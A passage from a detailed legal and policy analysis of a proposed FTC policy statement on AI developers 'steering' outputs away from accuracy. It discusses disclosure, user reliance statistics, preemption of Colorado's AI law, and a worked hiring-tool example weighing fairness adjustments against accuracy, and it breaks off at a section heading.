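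The developer of the nuclear power chatbot could probably comply by telling users, in a line beside the text box that is visible in every session, that the assistant overstates the dangers of nuclear power. Users would learn nothing about the figures from a sentence such as "our models reflect our values." Steptoe expects the FTC to reject such boilerplate but finds little guidance in the proposal on what would be enough.

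Better wording may not solve some practical problems. Developers make so many choices in training a model that nobody would read a full list. They would have to select the choices that matter to users, which requires the same judgment about expectations that the FTC finds difficult. It is also unclear where the notice should go when one company builds the model and another puts it into a product. A person using a bank's chatbot, for example, may never see a page written by the model's developer.

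Steptoe suggests that companies that alter outputs because of a state law prominently disclose that their system puts compliance with that law ahead of consumers' expectations of accuracy. Few companies would want to publish such a statement, and it would be untrue if the change had not reduced accuracy.

### The FTC's earlier AI cases

The FTC cites its own enforcement cases as part of its evidence. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a replacement for a human lawyer, and a more recent one was against Air AI over how well its customer service product worked. Sayyed adds other cases, including one against Evolv Technologies, and says that ordinary deception analysis works well when a company claims without evidence that, for example, its system detects weapons.

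These cases show that AI companies are subject to Section 5, which neither Sayyed nor ICLE disputes, but they are less useful as precedents for the new theory. Free Press (2026) observes that the earlier cases involved deceptive claims about the use of AI. To win such a case, the FTC has to compare a claim with what the product does. In a steering case, it would also have to prove what the developer was trying to do, probably from training instructions and internal messages, and show that consumers had expected something else.

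In December 2025, the FTC reopened and set aside its 2024 consent order against Rytr, a generative AI company. According to PPC Land, the agency cites this as evidence that it avoids burdening AI innovation without good reason.

### The claim that over 90% of users do not check

To show how much people rely on AI, the FTC says that consumers accept outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time". It cites a March 2026 *Forbes* column about a study by Anthropic. The column's headline gives the figure as 91% of users.

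In that study, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. The researchers included only conversations with several exchanges. They used an AI model to record whether each conversation contained each of eleven behaviours that they associate with skilled use of AI, such as clarifying a goal, questioning the model's reasoning or checking a fact.

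The figure describes conversations in which no fact-checking was visible. The researchers could not see whether a user looked up Claude's answer in another tab or already knew enough to judge it, and they list this among the study's limitations. They also counted conversations rather than people, so the column's headline about "users" is wrong. Someone who checks only the one answer in ten that matters to her would appear in the data mostly as someone who doesn't check. Many conversations also contain little to check, such as those asking for help with the tone of an email.

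Anthropic warns that its sample probably leans towards early adopters and does not represent the general population. It also found that in 85.7% of the conversations users refined their work over several exchanges "rather than accepting the first response". This doesn't fit very well with the FTC's picture of consumers who accept what they get, although refining work is not the same as checking facts.

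By contrast, F-Secure's survey *AI chatbots* (2026) found that 35.5% of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain said they rarely or never check a response that sounds confident, which suggests that most people check at least sometimes. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and F-Secure has an interest in the subject because it sells security products. The true rate of checking is probably somewhere between what the two sources suggest, but neither is enough to determine where.

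The exact rate may not matter much to the FTC's argument. Sayyed accepts that the figure may show reliance, but points out that it doesn't measure what people think developers train their systems to do. People might rely just as heavily on a chatbot they expected to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

### What companies promise and what they warn

The FTC's evidence about expectations is therefore mostly marketing. The FTC says that AI companies heavily promote what they sell as a way to "distill all of human knowledge", and it quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". ICLE replies that the same companies tell users not to expect perfect accuracy. The table compares marketing that PPC Land and Szóka et al. found in the FTC's proposal with warnings that ICLE collected.

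| Company | Marketing that the FTC cites | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure" | Outputs may contain "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" |
| OpenAI | "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" | Outputs "may not always be accurate" |
| xAI | Grok is a "truth-seeking AI companion" | Users should do their own research and not rely on outputs as truth |

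ICLE found similar warnings from Google, DeepSeek and Gab AI. It sees little reason to think a reasonable consumer would expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality, since none of these companies promises either. ICLE considers a phrase like "truth-seeking" to be puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that consumers don't take literally, and thinks the detailed warnings outweigh it.

The FTC could answer that it judges marketing by the overall, or "net", impression. Someone who reads that Grok seeks the truth and signs up without opening the terms of service has seen only the slogan. ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim. The FTC would find it harder to dismiss a short warning beside the text box.

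However, even a user who read all the terms would learn only that the system makes mistakes, not that the developer had caused some of them on purpose. Biscuits labelled "may contain traces of nuts" are not supposed to have nuts in the recipe, and the label doesn't tell a buyer whether they do. ICLE's reply works well against a claim that chatbots should always be right, but the FTC isn't making that claim, since it has excluded hallucinations.

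The same problem affects an argument by Szóka and colleagues, who stress that companies speak only of their "aim". They compare AI marketing with that of encyclopedias, whose publishers promised much more. In 1922, the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" and no political or religious bias. But if a company says it aims for accuracy while secretly aiming for something else, its statement about its aim is false, even if it never guaranteed the result.

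The FTC's argument is weaker on what the marketing means. Under the 1983 letter, it can rely on the advert alone to establish an implied claim only if the claim is reasonably clear from the advert. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers take the advert that way. Sayyed objects that the FTC has instead combined different companies' slogans into one promise that supposedly binds the whole industry. "Meet your thinking partner" isn't obviously a claim about how a company chooses its training objectives. A developer that never made such claims could reasonably ask why it should answer for a competitor's advertising.

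How much this matters depends on the question the user asked. The FTC might not need a survey in the nuclear power example, because it is hard to imagine a reasonable consumer who expects a chatbot to inflate death tolls on purpose. Other uses are less clear. According to PPC Land, the FTC cites Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for guidance about relationships, personal development and spirituality. That research suggests that people trust the system, but Sayyed points out that a question about a marriage has many defensible answers, so there is no single accurate answer against which to measure a distortion. He would limit the theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named.

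Competition might address some of the problem without the FTC. The agency said in the 1983 letter that it would look closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products have good reason to be honest. Sayyed thinks many chatbots fit this description. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticised its ideologically charged false outputs. That worked because people could see the errors. A user who gets a moderately inflated death toll has no particular reason to doubt it, and would have to check the figure elsewhere before market pressure could help correct it.

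## Whether federal law can displace the Colorado statute

The FTC argues for preemption in two sentences and cites one case. It says that federal law impliedly preempts a state law "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and that a state law forcing an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5. The law firm Reed Smith quotes both sentences in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

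Hardly anyone disputes either sentence. If Colorado ordered companies to lie to their customers, a court would very probably hold that Section 5 overrides the order. But the FTC also needs a reason to think that SB 26-189 requires companies to deceive people, or at least makes deception so likely that the statute obstructs Section 5.

### What the FTC says about each Colorado law

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC reads SB 24-205 as having imposed a broad duty on AI companies to avoid outputs that could produce a disparate impact, even if the impact came from a customer's foreseeable use of them. This summary leaves out the word "unlawful". In Colorado Revised Statutes' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the old law defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so a disparity that broke no other law arguably didn't count. President Trump also dropped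 "unlawful" when he quoted the definition in his December 2025 order.

The FTC addresses the new law in a footnote, acknowledging that Colorado "materially revised" the act but saying the new version "poses many of the same concerns", PPC Land reports. The FTC reasons that AI companies may still be liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of their products.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, names "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as a law that might lead a company to steer its system. Some press coverage gives the impression that the FTC was attacking only the repealed law. A Stateline story that Westword and News From The States both ran described the target as a Colorado law that "had banned" algorithmic discrimination.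 The FTC is partly to blame for the confusion, because its July announcement referred only to "Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act" and didn't mention that the state had rewritten it.

The FTC is right that section 6-1-1707 can make a developer pay when a customer uses its product to discriminate. But the section covers only uses that the developer intended, promoted or provided for, whereas the FTC read the old law as covering any foreseeable use of an output. Suppose a landlord ignores a chatbot's usage policy and asks it to choose between two tenants. The developer could probably have foreseen this, but it would owe nothing under the section.

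According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, SB 26-189 clarifies that existing anti-discrimination law covers developers and deployers. The FTC's worry about disparate impact therefore applies only where that law already prohibits unintended disparities. ICLE complains that the FTC doesn't analyse the state laws it criticises, and this limit is a good example of what the agency missed.

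In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that it "is itself inaccurate" to describe SB 26-189 as requiring companies to suppress accuracy. They are right about the statute, but the FTC makes a more careful claim. It predicts that a company might put goals such as "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy because it fears liability, and then stay silent to hide the loss. A prediction about how companies will react to the law is a much weaker basis for preemption than a duty in the law itself.

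### Why "no defence" does not mean "preempted"

The FTC makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that trying to comply with state law doesn't excuse a company for deceiving its customers, and that Section 5 overrides the state law.

The first claim has good support. The agency says that "Congress did not provide state-law safe harbors", and Sayyed cites two appeals court decisions that support this. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), a mail-order retailer had been suing customers over unpaid bills in Illinois courts, far from where many of them lived. The court held that the FTC could stop this even if it was proper under Illinois law. In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), another court upheld an FTC rule that barred lenders from using certain remedies against borrowers, even though state law permitted those remedies.

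Both cases concerned unfairness, but nothing suggests that state law would be a better excuse for deception. The cases are limited in one respect, because Illinois allowed Spiegel to sue distant customers but didn't require it to, so Spiegel could obey the FTC by stopping. A company that a state had ordered to deceive people would be in a worse position, and would have to argue that the order was invalid.

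The first claim can be true without the second. Suppose a state limits the salt in bread, and a bakery changes its recipe to comply but keeps advertising "the same recipe since 1950". The FTC could charge the bakery with deception, and the bakery couldn't defend itself by pointing to the salt limit. But the limit would still be valid, because the state never required the bakery to lie about its recipe.

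Sayyed makes the same argument about AI. A company deceives people when what it tells them doesn't match what it sells them, so it can cure the deception by changing what it tells them. He recommends that the FTC delete its discussion of preemption and say only that complying with state law is no defence. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also accept that it is no defence, and ICLE suspects that this may be all the FTC means. If so, the agency could have said it without mentioning preemption.

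### How the FTC Act has coexisted with state law

The FTC cites only one case on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988). Michigan required interstate gas pipeline companies to get the state's approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this requirement, because Congress had given a federal commission comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates and facilities, including tools for examining how pipelines were financed.

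The FTC correctly cites the case for the general rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the case is a poor model for Section 5. Michigan was regulating a subject that Congress had assigned in detail to a federal agency. Section 5 is a short, general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and has no provisions on software design.

Courts also have not treated consumer protection as reserved for the federal government. In *Brief comment period for FTC's AI policy statement ends soon*, the advocacy group Public Citizen points out that every state has a law modelled on Section 5. TechFreedom quotes *Kellogg Co. v. Mattox*, in which a federal court in Texas held in 1991 that such laws are valid unless they clash with federal law so badly that "both cannot stand". The judge took the rule from a 1965 decision and observed that the FTC had encouraged states to pass these laws because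 it couldn't police the market alone.

ICLE also cites two rulings on related federal laws. In *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law left states free to offer their own antitrust remedies. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the federal law on children's online privacy, which the FTC enforces, did not preempt the state-law claims before it.

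These rulings don't rule out preemption under Section 5. The Texas court's rule has an exception for state laws that conflict with federal law. But the FTC would be asking a court to find a conflict in an area where state and federal law have overlapped for decades, and where the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress meant to leave state law alone. ICLE and Sayyed both trace that presumption to *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947).

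### Whether a company can obey both laws

Impossibility preemption applies only when no one can obey both the state law and the federal law. Two Supreme Court cases about drug labels show when that condition is met.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who lost an arm after an injection of a brand-name drug sued the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. The manufacturer said it couldn't have changed a label that federal regulators had approved. The Court disagreed, because federal rules let the company strengthen a warning on its own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the defendants made generic drugs, and federal law required their labels to match those of the brand-name version. They couldn't independently add the warning state law required, so the Court held that federal law preempted the claims.

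A developer in Colorado looks much more like the company in *Wyeth*. If a vendor's hiring tool rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from one ethnic group, the vendor could be liable, and it might respond by changing how the tool scores people. The FTC reads Section 5 as then requiring the vendor to correct any false beliefs its customers would otherwise hold about the scores. Nothing in SB 26-189 prevents this. In fact, the law requires developers to tell deployers about changes that are likely to affect the system's outputs, although a vague notice might comply with Colorado law and still fall short of what the FTC wants.

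The same was true of SB 24-205, which required reasonable care against discrimination but didn't require anyone to keep quiet about the precautions they took. So even if the FTC is right that the two laws raise similar concerns, that doesn't help it show that complying with both state and federal law is impossible.

The FTC's best chance of showing impossibility is probably a practical problem with disclosure. Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as requiring disclosures that would change the expectations of customers or other people a company uses the system on, such as employees. A vendor may have no contact with job applicants, who see only the employer's website. The FTC could compare the vendor to the generic drug makers, who couldn't change their labels without someone else's help.

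But the generic drug makers could not comply because federal law prohibited them from acting alone. No law stops the vendor from making disclosure a term of its contracts, and an employer that refused could buy a different tool. The vendor may lose some sales, but it could still comply. ICLE says it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with Section 5.

### Whether the Colorado law obstructs Section 5

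The FTC has a better argument under obstacle preemption, which applies even when a company could obey both laws, as Honda could have in the airbag case *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because they pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully or administer consistently.

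The details of section 6-1-1707 make this more plausible than the FTC's two sentences do. The section restricts indemnity clauses, so a vendor can't simply pass the cost of its own violations on to its customers. If the vendor adjusts its scores to reduce its risk of liability, it has reasons not to disclose the adjustment. Employers may prefer a competitor that hasn't announced one, and a rejected applicant might use the disclosure as evidence that the adjustment discriminated against her. When a law gives companies a strong incentive to change a product and reasons not to disclose the change, some will probably hide it. The FTC could argue that Congress passed Section 5 to prevent such concealment.

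This argument is serious but probably fails. The salt limit also gives bakeries a reason to change their recipes and keep quiet about it. Almost any law that makes a product less attractive to buyers, or cheaper to make badly, gives companies a similar reason. If an incentive to deceive were enough for preemption, Section 5 would preempt a large part of state product regulation, and nobody seems to have read it that way since Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938. The FTC can also address deception more directly by suing the companies that deceive people, and SB 26-189 doesn't take away any of its power to do so.

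*Geier* is also less helpful to the FTC than it first appears, because a binding federal rule gave the carmakers in that case their choice of restraint system. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC has no comparable rule. Nothing in Section 5 suggests that Congress decided to leave AI developers free from liability for discrimination so that they would be more candid with their customers.

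ICLE relies on *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), in which Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges must look for a preemptive purpose in a statute's text and structure. He wrote only for a plurality, so the opinion doesn't bind lower courts as a majority opinion would. But it suggests that several justices would be skeptical of a preemption argument based on Section 5's general aim of protecting consumers.

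Another difficulty is that much of the pressure comes from the older discrimination laws that section 6-1-1707 refers to, rather than from SB 26-189 itself. If a vendor's fear of liability makes the section an obstacle, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act would seem to be an obstacle too whenever an employer uses software. Federal law creates similar pressure. In 1991, Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into the main federal statute on employment discrimination, which gives employers a reason to demand tools that don't have such an impact. It would be odd if Congress had also meant Section 5 to override state laws with the same effect.

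The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that concealment is happening on a large scale, but it hasn't tried to. SB 26-189 doesn't apply to decisions made before 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how developers respond to it. EPIC (2026) objects that the FTC hasn't shown how compliance with a state law amounts to deception. If the agency had evidence that most vendors in Colorado were secretly adjusting their scores and couldn't realistically disclose this, it might persuade a court to limit some applications of section 6-1-1707, but the notice and correction provisions would still have nothing to do with the problem.

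### What the FTC's supporters argue

Some commenters sympathise with the FTC, but they mostly object to state AI laws on grounds other than the FTC's. R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks the FTC is right to worry about a patchwork of state rules. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue that companies can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state ends up setting the standard for everyone. They also think Colorado overstepped by making AI systems incorporate a discriminatory ideology.

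Even so, they say Congress should write a national framework, and they oppose using Section 5 to police AI systems' output. They object to burdens on interstate commerce, which would be just as heavy if every developer disclosed everything. A court could accept this objection in full and still find no conflict between the Colorado statute and a ban on deception.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly credits the FTC with drawing attention to the free speech problems of state laws, but urges restraint about the agency's own authority. Sayyed also thinks that if a state unconstitutionally forces companies to alter their systems' output, the remedy is a First Amendment challenge. He cites *Chiles v. Salazar*, the March 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled against Colorado over its restrictions on what licensed counsellors may say in talk therapy.

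The FTC seems to recognise that the First Amendment and preemption are separate questions. In a footnote that ICLE quotes, it says that a law restricting truthful speech because someone else might use that speech to discriminate "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny", but it calls that issue "orthogonal" to the FTC Act. If the FTC is right about the First Amendment, opponents of section 6-1-1707 have a better argument there than in preemption.

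The FTC is using consumer protection law to argue for preempting state laws that go further than the current administration likes. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration that favoured more regulation could use the same reasoning against states with different politics. If a state restricted what chatbots could tell people about abortion, for instance, a future FTC might say that the state was pressuring companies to suppress accurate answers.

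### What weight a court would give the FTC's view

Twenty-one attorneys general signed the comment led by the Massachusetts Attorney General. They represent Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont, Washington and the District of Columbia. Phil Weiser, whose office will enforce SB 26-189, signed for Colorado.

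They support their objection that the FTC has no authority to declare a state law preempted by citing *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). In that case, the Supreme Court said that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, and so can't preempt state law on its own. They add that states have passed laws against discrimination throughout the FTC's history and applied them to new technologies, including software, without creating the impossible situations the agency describes.

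The objection is correct but doesn't fully answer the FTC. The agency can reply that Congress preempted conflicting state laws when it passed Section 5, and that the FTC is only explaining the consequences, not preempting anything by its own authority. If SB 26-189 did conflict with Section 5, a court would have to recognize the conflict even if the FTC had never published a statement.

The attorneys general also cite *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings. The Court said that when Congress spells out how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that the statute preempts nothing more. But that inference doesn't apply to Section 5, which has no preemption clause.

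If the FTC is only explaining Section 5, a court must decide how much weight to give its explanation. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Supreme Court held that interpretations in "policy statements, agency manuals, and enforcement guidelines" lack the force of law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it held that courts must use their own judgment about what a statute means, even when the statute is ambiguous.

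A court may still find an agency's view persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). How persuasive depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Taking public comment should help the FTC a little. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Court discounted the Labor Department's reading of its own rules partly because the public had no chance to comment on it.

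The FTC does badly on the other factors. Its reasoning on preemption is two sentences long and skips the disputed step. Its position is also hard to reconcile with its history of encouraging states to pass their own consumer laws. The FTC could improve its reasoning in a final version by identifying a specific duty in SB 26-189 and answering the objection about disclosure.

*Wyeth* is also relevant because the Food and Drug Administration had claimed, in the preamble to a regulation, that lawsuits like the patient's obstructed federal law. The Court gave this claim no weight. Sayyed cites the case for the rule that an agency's views on preemption deserve little weight when it announces them without notice and comment. The FTC has partly avoided that problem, since the states were able to comment. But the Court also considered whether the agency had explained how the state law interfered with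 the federal one, and the FTC has not explained this.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite an earlier case in which an agency tried to enforce a policy statement. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued a statement of principles for an open internet and said it was not adopting rules. Three years later, it relied on those principles to order the cable company Comcast to change how it handled file-sharing traffic. An appeals court threw out the order in *Comcast Corp. v. FCC* (2010), holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Public Knowledge and another group, Free Press, had filed the original complaint against Comcast.

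The FCC lost *Comcast* because it couldn't tie its order to any responsibility that Congress had given it, whereas Congress clearly gave the FTC responsibility for deception. *Comcast* therefore casts doubt on the FTC's preemption claim, but it wouldn't stop the agency from suing a company that deceived its customers about how it trained a model.

The FTC could instead try to make a binding rule under section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets it define specific deceptive practices through a long procedure with hearings and judicial review. Sayyed says this is the lawful way to create an industry-wide obligation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think even a rule would fail if it set national standards for AI outputs or overrode state AI laws. They cite the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and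 political significance.

Their argument is strong against a rule that broad. A narrower rule, such as one requiring developers to disclose certain training objectives, would be much closer to what Congress authorised. But it would preempt only state laws that interfered with the disclosure, and SB 26-189 doesn't appear to interfere with it.

### How the question could reach a court

If the FTC sued a developer for secretly steering its system, the developer could argue that it was trying to avoid liability in Colorado. The case would test the claim that state law is no defence. Under *Spiegel*, the court would probably rule for the FTC without deciding whether SB 26-189 is valid.

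A developer is more likely to raise preemption itself, as a defendant. Colorado's attorney general can sue over missing notices or documents once the law takes effect, but the FTC's theory has little bearing on those duties. It fits a discrimination lawsuit better. If a rejected applicant sued both the employer and the vendor of its hiring tool, the vendor could argue that Section 5 preempts section 6-1-1707. That argument would be awkward because the vendor would have to explain why it couldn't avoid discriminating without also misleading its customers.

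A company could also ask a federal court to block SB 26-189 before anyone enforces it, as xAI did with SB 24-205, or the Justice Department could sue Colorado directly. According to law firms and news reports, xAI and the Justice Department both made constitutional claims in their April 2026 complaints and didn't rely on the FTC Act. Those claims don't require a conflict with Section 5 of that act.

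Colorado might prefer to sue first. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, written when the President's order was still a draft, Weiser said the state would go to court if the administration adopted the order, though he also told Congress that the best framework would displace state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce federal standards. But a lawsuit against the FTC's proposal could fail because courts generally review only an agency's final actions. Even a final policy statement might not qualify, since it wouldn't require Colorado or any company to do anything.

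## A hiring tool adjusted for bias

The FTC assumes that a company makes its system less accurate when it reduces discriminatory outcomes. Its theory concerns outputs steered away from what Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) calls "a correct answer". For a tool that screens job applicants, the correct answer is presumably to pick the people who can do the job and reject those who can't. Whether making the results more even moves the tool away from that answer depends on why they were uneven.

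### An invented example with two explanations

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for warehouse jobs. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A vendor's screening tool picks 200 people from A and 120 from B. In both groups, 80% of the people it picks are qualified.

The employer can't tell from these figures whether the tool treats B badly, because that depends on how many qualified people the tool rejected. The gap has two possible explanations.

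One possible cause of the disparity is bad data. Suppose 200 people in each group are qualified, but many in B learned the work through temp agencies, and the tool doesn't count agency work as experience. It selects 160 of the qualified people in A but only 96 in B. It also correctly rejects 260 unqualified people in A and 276 in B, so it is right about 792 of the 1,000 applicants, or 79.2%. If the vendor corrects the data so that the tool is as accurate for B as for A, the disparity disappears because the tool selects 200 people from each group, and its accuracy rises to 84%.

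The other explanation is a real gap in qualifications. Suppose 200 people in A are qualified but only 120 in B, perhaps because local warehouses hired few people from B in the past, so fewer of them have any experience. The tool now finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and is right 87.2% of the time. The vendor has no data error to fix, so it has to lower the cutoff score for B to get more even results. If the tool then picks 40 more people from B and only 10 are qualified, it makes 10 more correct decisions and 30 new mistakes, and its accuracy falls to 85.2%.

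| | Bad data, before | Bad data, after the fix | Real gap, before | Real gap, after lowering B's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked from A and from B | 200 and 120 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 120 | 200 and 160 |
| Share of picked people who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Share of qualified people in A who get picked | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people in B who get picked | 48% | 80% | 80% | 88% |
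| Applicants judged correctly | 79.2% | 84% | 87.2% | 85.2% |

A vendor might stop at 40 extra people because of the four-fifths rule, an old rule of thumb in American employment law. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. The tool picks 40% of A, and the 40 extra people raise B's rate from 24% to 32%, exactly four-fifths of A's rate.

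In the real-gap case, the adjustment makes the tool fairer by one measure and less fair by another. The selection rates are closer together, but a qualified person in B now has a better chance of being selected than a qualified person in A, whereas their chances were the same before.

The vendor could work out which explanation is right by checking a sample of the 380 people from B that its tool rejected. If the data is bad, 104 of the 380 (27%) were qualified, compared with only 24 (6%) if the gap is real. But an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, which means many vendors would be guessing.

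### What the employer was promised

Suppose the vendor advertised that its tool finds the applicants most likely to do the job well. If the problem was bad data, correcting it makes the tool better at what was advertised, so the FTC's deception theory doesn't apply. That holds even if the vendor acted only because it feared a discrimination lawsuit, since motive doesn't matter to deception. A release note saying that the tool now counts agency work would be enough to tell the employer what had changed.

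The vendor might face more legal risk if it knew about the error and didn't fix it. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other attorneys general say a tool that rejects qualified people because of a protected characteristic could itself be unfair or deceptive if the vendor sells it as a lawful way to screen applicants. They cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age.

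The FTC's theory fits the real-gap case if the vendor lowers the cutoff secretly. The employer thinks it is getting the tool's best guess about each person, but the share of qualified people on its list has dropped from 80% to 74%, and is only 66% among those picked from B. It will waste time and money on some of the extra 30. That information is about how well the product performs, so the FTC could presume it is material. It doesn't matter that the buyer is a business, because the FTC has long counted businesses and workers as consumers, as the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out.

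The vendor could instead tell the employer that it lowers the cutoff for any group whose selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and that in testing this reduced the share of selected candidates who were qualified from 80% to 74%. The tool would still be right 85.2% of the time, but the employer would know what it was buying and could choose a competitor. If the disclosure were prominent enough to meet the FTC's condition, the agency would have no basis for a deception claim.

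That wouldn't make the adjustment legal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores for different races on employment-related tests, which is a problem if A and B are racial groups. A court would have to decide whether the tool's score counts as a test, but an employer would be taking a considerable risk.

The attorneys general say it is fairer to assume that buyers expect products to comply with the law, so an adjustment made to comply with anti-discrimination law shouldn't surprise anyone. This argument works well for the agency-work fix, but the 1991 ban complicates it. An employer that expects a lawful tool would also expect it not to have a separate cutoff for each race, so secret cutoffs would mislead the employer even more.

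The real-gap case could meet even Sayyed's proposed narrower test, because one of his examples of something verifiable is whether a system "avoided specified data". If the vendor had advertised that its tool ignores race, the claim would be plainly false, because a vendor can't set a cutoff for B without knowing or inferring who is in B.

### What studies have found

Much research on fairness in machine learning assumes that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper about property tax assessments, explains when that has to be true. If the most accurate model makes different errors for different groups, and nobody can make it more accurate for the worst-off group, the only way to even out the errors is to make it less accurate for everyone else. But the paper also cites earlier projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting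 more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. The agency-work fix is the same kind of change.

Lowering a cutoff is different, and it can be expensive. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations of post-processing, which means changing a model's decisions after it has scored everyone. It measures unfairness by the gap between groups' selection rates (16 percentage points in the warehouse example, before any adjustment). Five of the evaluations allow a calculation of the cost in accuracy:

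- On a dataset called FairGround, the constraints removed 96 to 97% of the gap for all three types of model. One type lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 14.8, but the third lost only 1.0.
- On MEPS, a dataset about medical spending, models lost between 7.1 and 13.3 points.
- On a student dataset, one model lost 7.6 points for a modest improvement, and another lost the same amount while its gap got wider.
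- On COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants, and Folktables, which comes from US census surveys, the cost was 3.5 points or less. One model became slightly more accurate.

These results are good evidence that the FTC's worry has some basis. They are less useful for estimating what a hiring vendor would lose, since none of the five datasets covers screening job applicants. Part of the measured loss also comes from a change in what the system was optimised for, so the figures don't isolate the loss due to fairness. The constraints on FairGround also closed nearly the whole gap, while the warehouse vendor closed half of its own and lost two points.

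*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) suggests that the losses are not due to clumsy methods. It imposed four conditions at once, with a small tolerance. In hiring terms, the groups would need similar selection rates overall, among qualified people, and among unqualified people, as well as a similar share of qualified people among those picked. Even an "oracle", an idealised method used as a benchmark, lost accuracy on both datasets, COMPAS and a census dataset about income. The study's own methods came close to the oracle's accuracy and changed only about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the census dataset, compared with the 4% that the warehouse vendor changed.

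A company can also adjust its tool without making it fairer. In tests on clinical data, *FairSelect* (2026) found that only a minority of runs using a single fairness method improved fairness. Several methods reduced disparities substantially, but they also made the model much worse at ranking patients.

The study closest to the warehouse example is more encouraging. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare Match Score, a model built for hiring, with general-purpose language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Given one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, Match Score ranked the suitable one higher roughly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general models. Its selection rates were also significantly more even across gender and race. The researchers concluded that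 employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

They were evaluating their own company's product, though, and they compared different models instead of testing one model before and after an adjustment. So the result suggests that a better tool can be fairer and more accurate than a worse one, but it doesn't show what a vendor would lose by adjusting its existing tool.

Some developers make that choice explicitly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes models trained to score candidates from their biographies. It chooses among them by looking for a Pareto front, the set of models that can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair. A vendor that worked this way would have a record of how much accuracy it gave up. It could disclose that record to customers,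 and the FTC could demand it in an investigation.

Nearly all of this evidence has a weakness, because researchers usually measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. Suppose the employer's records miss 80 of the 200 qualified people in B because past managers ignored agency work too. A researcher using those records would count 120 qualified people in B and conclude that the gap was real. When the vendor corrected the tool, its measured accuracy would fall even though the tool had improved. Some of the accuracy losses reported in the literature may therefore be partly an effect of bad records, and nobody can tell how much without better information about the people concerned.

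### The argument that bias is a kind of inaccuracy

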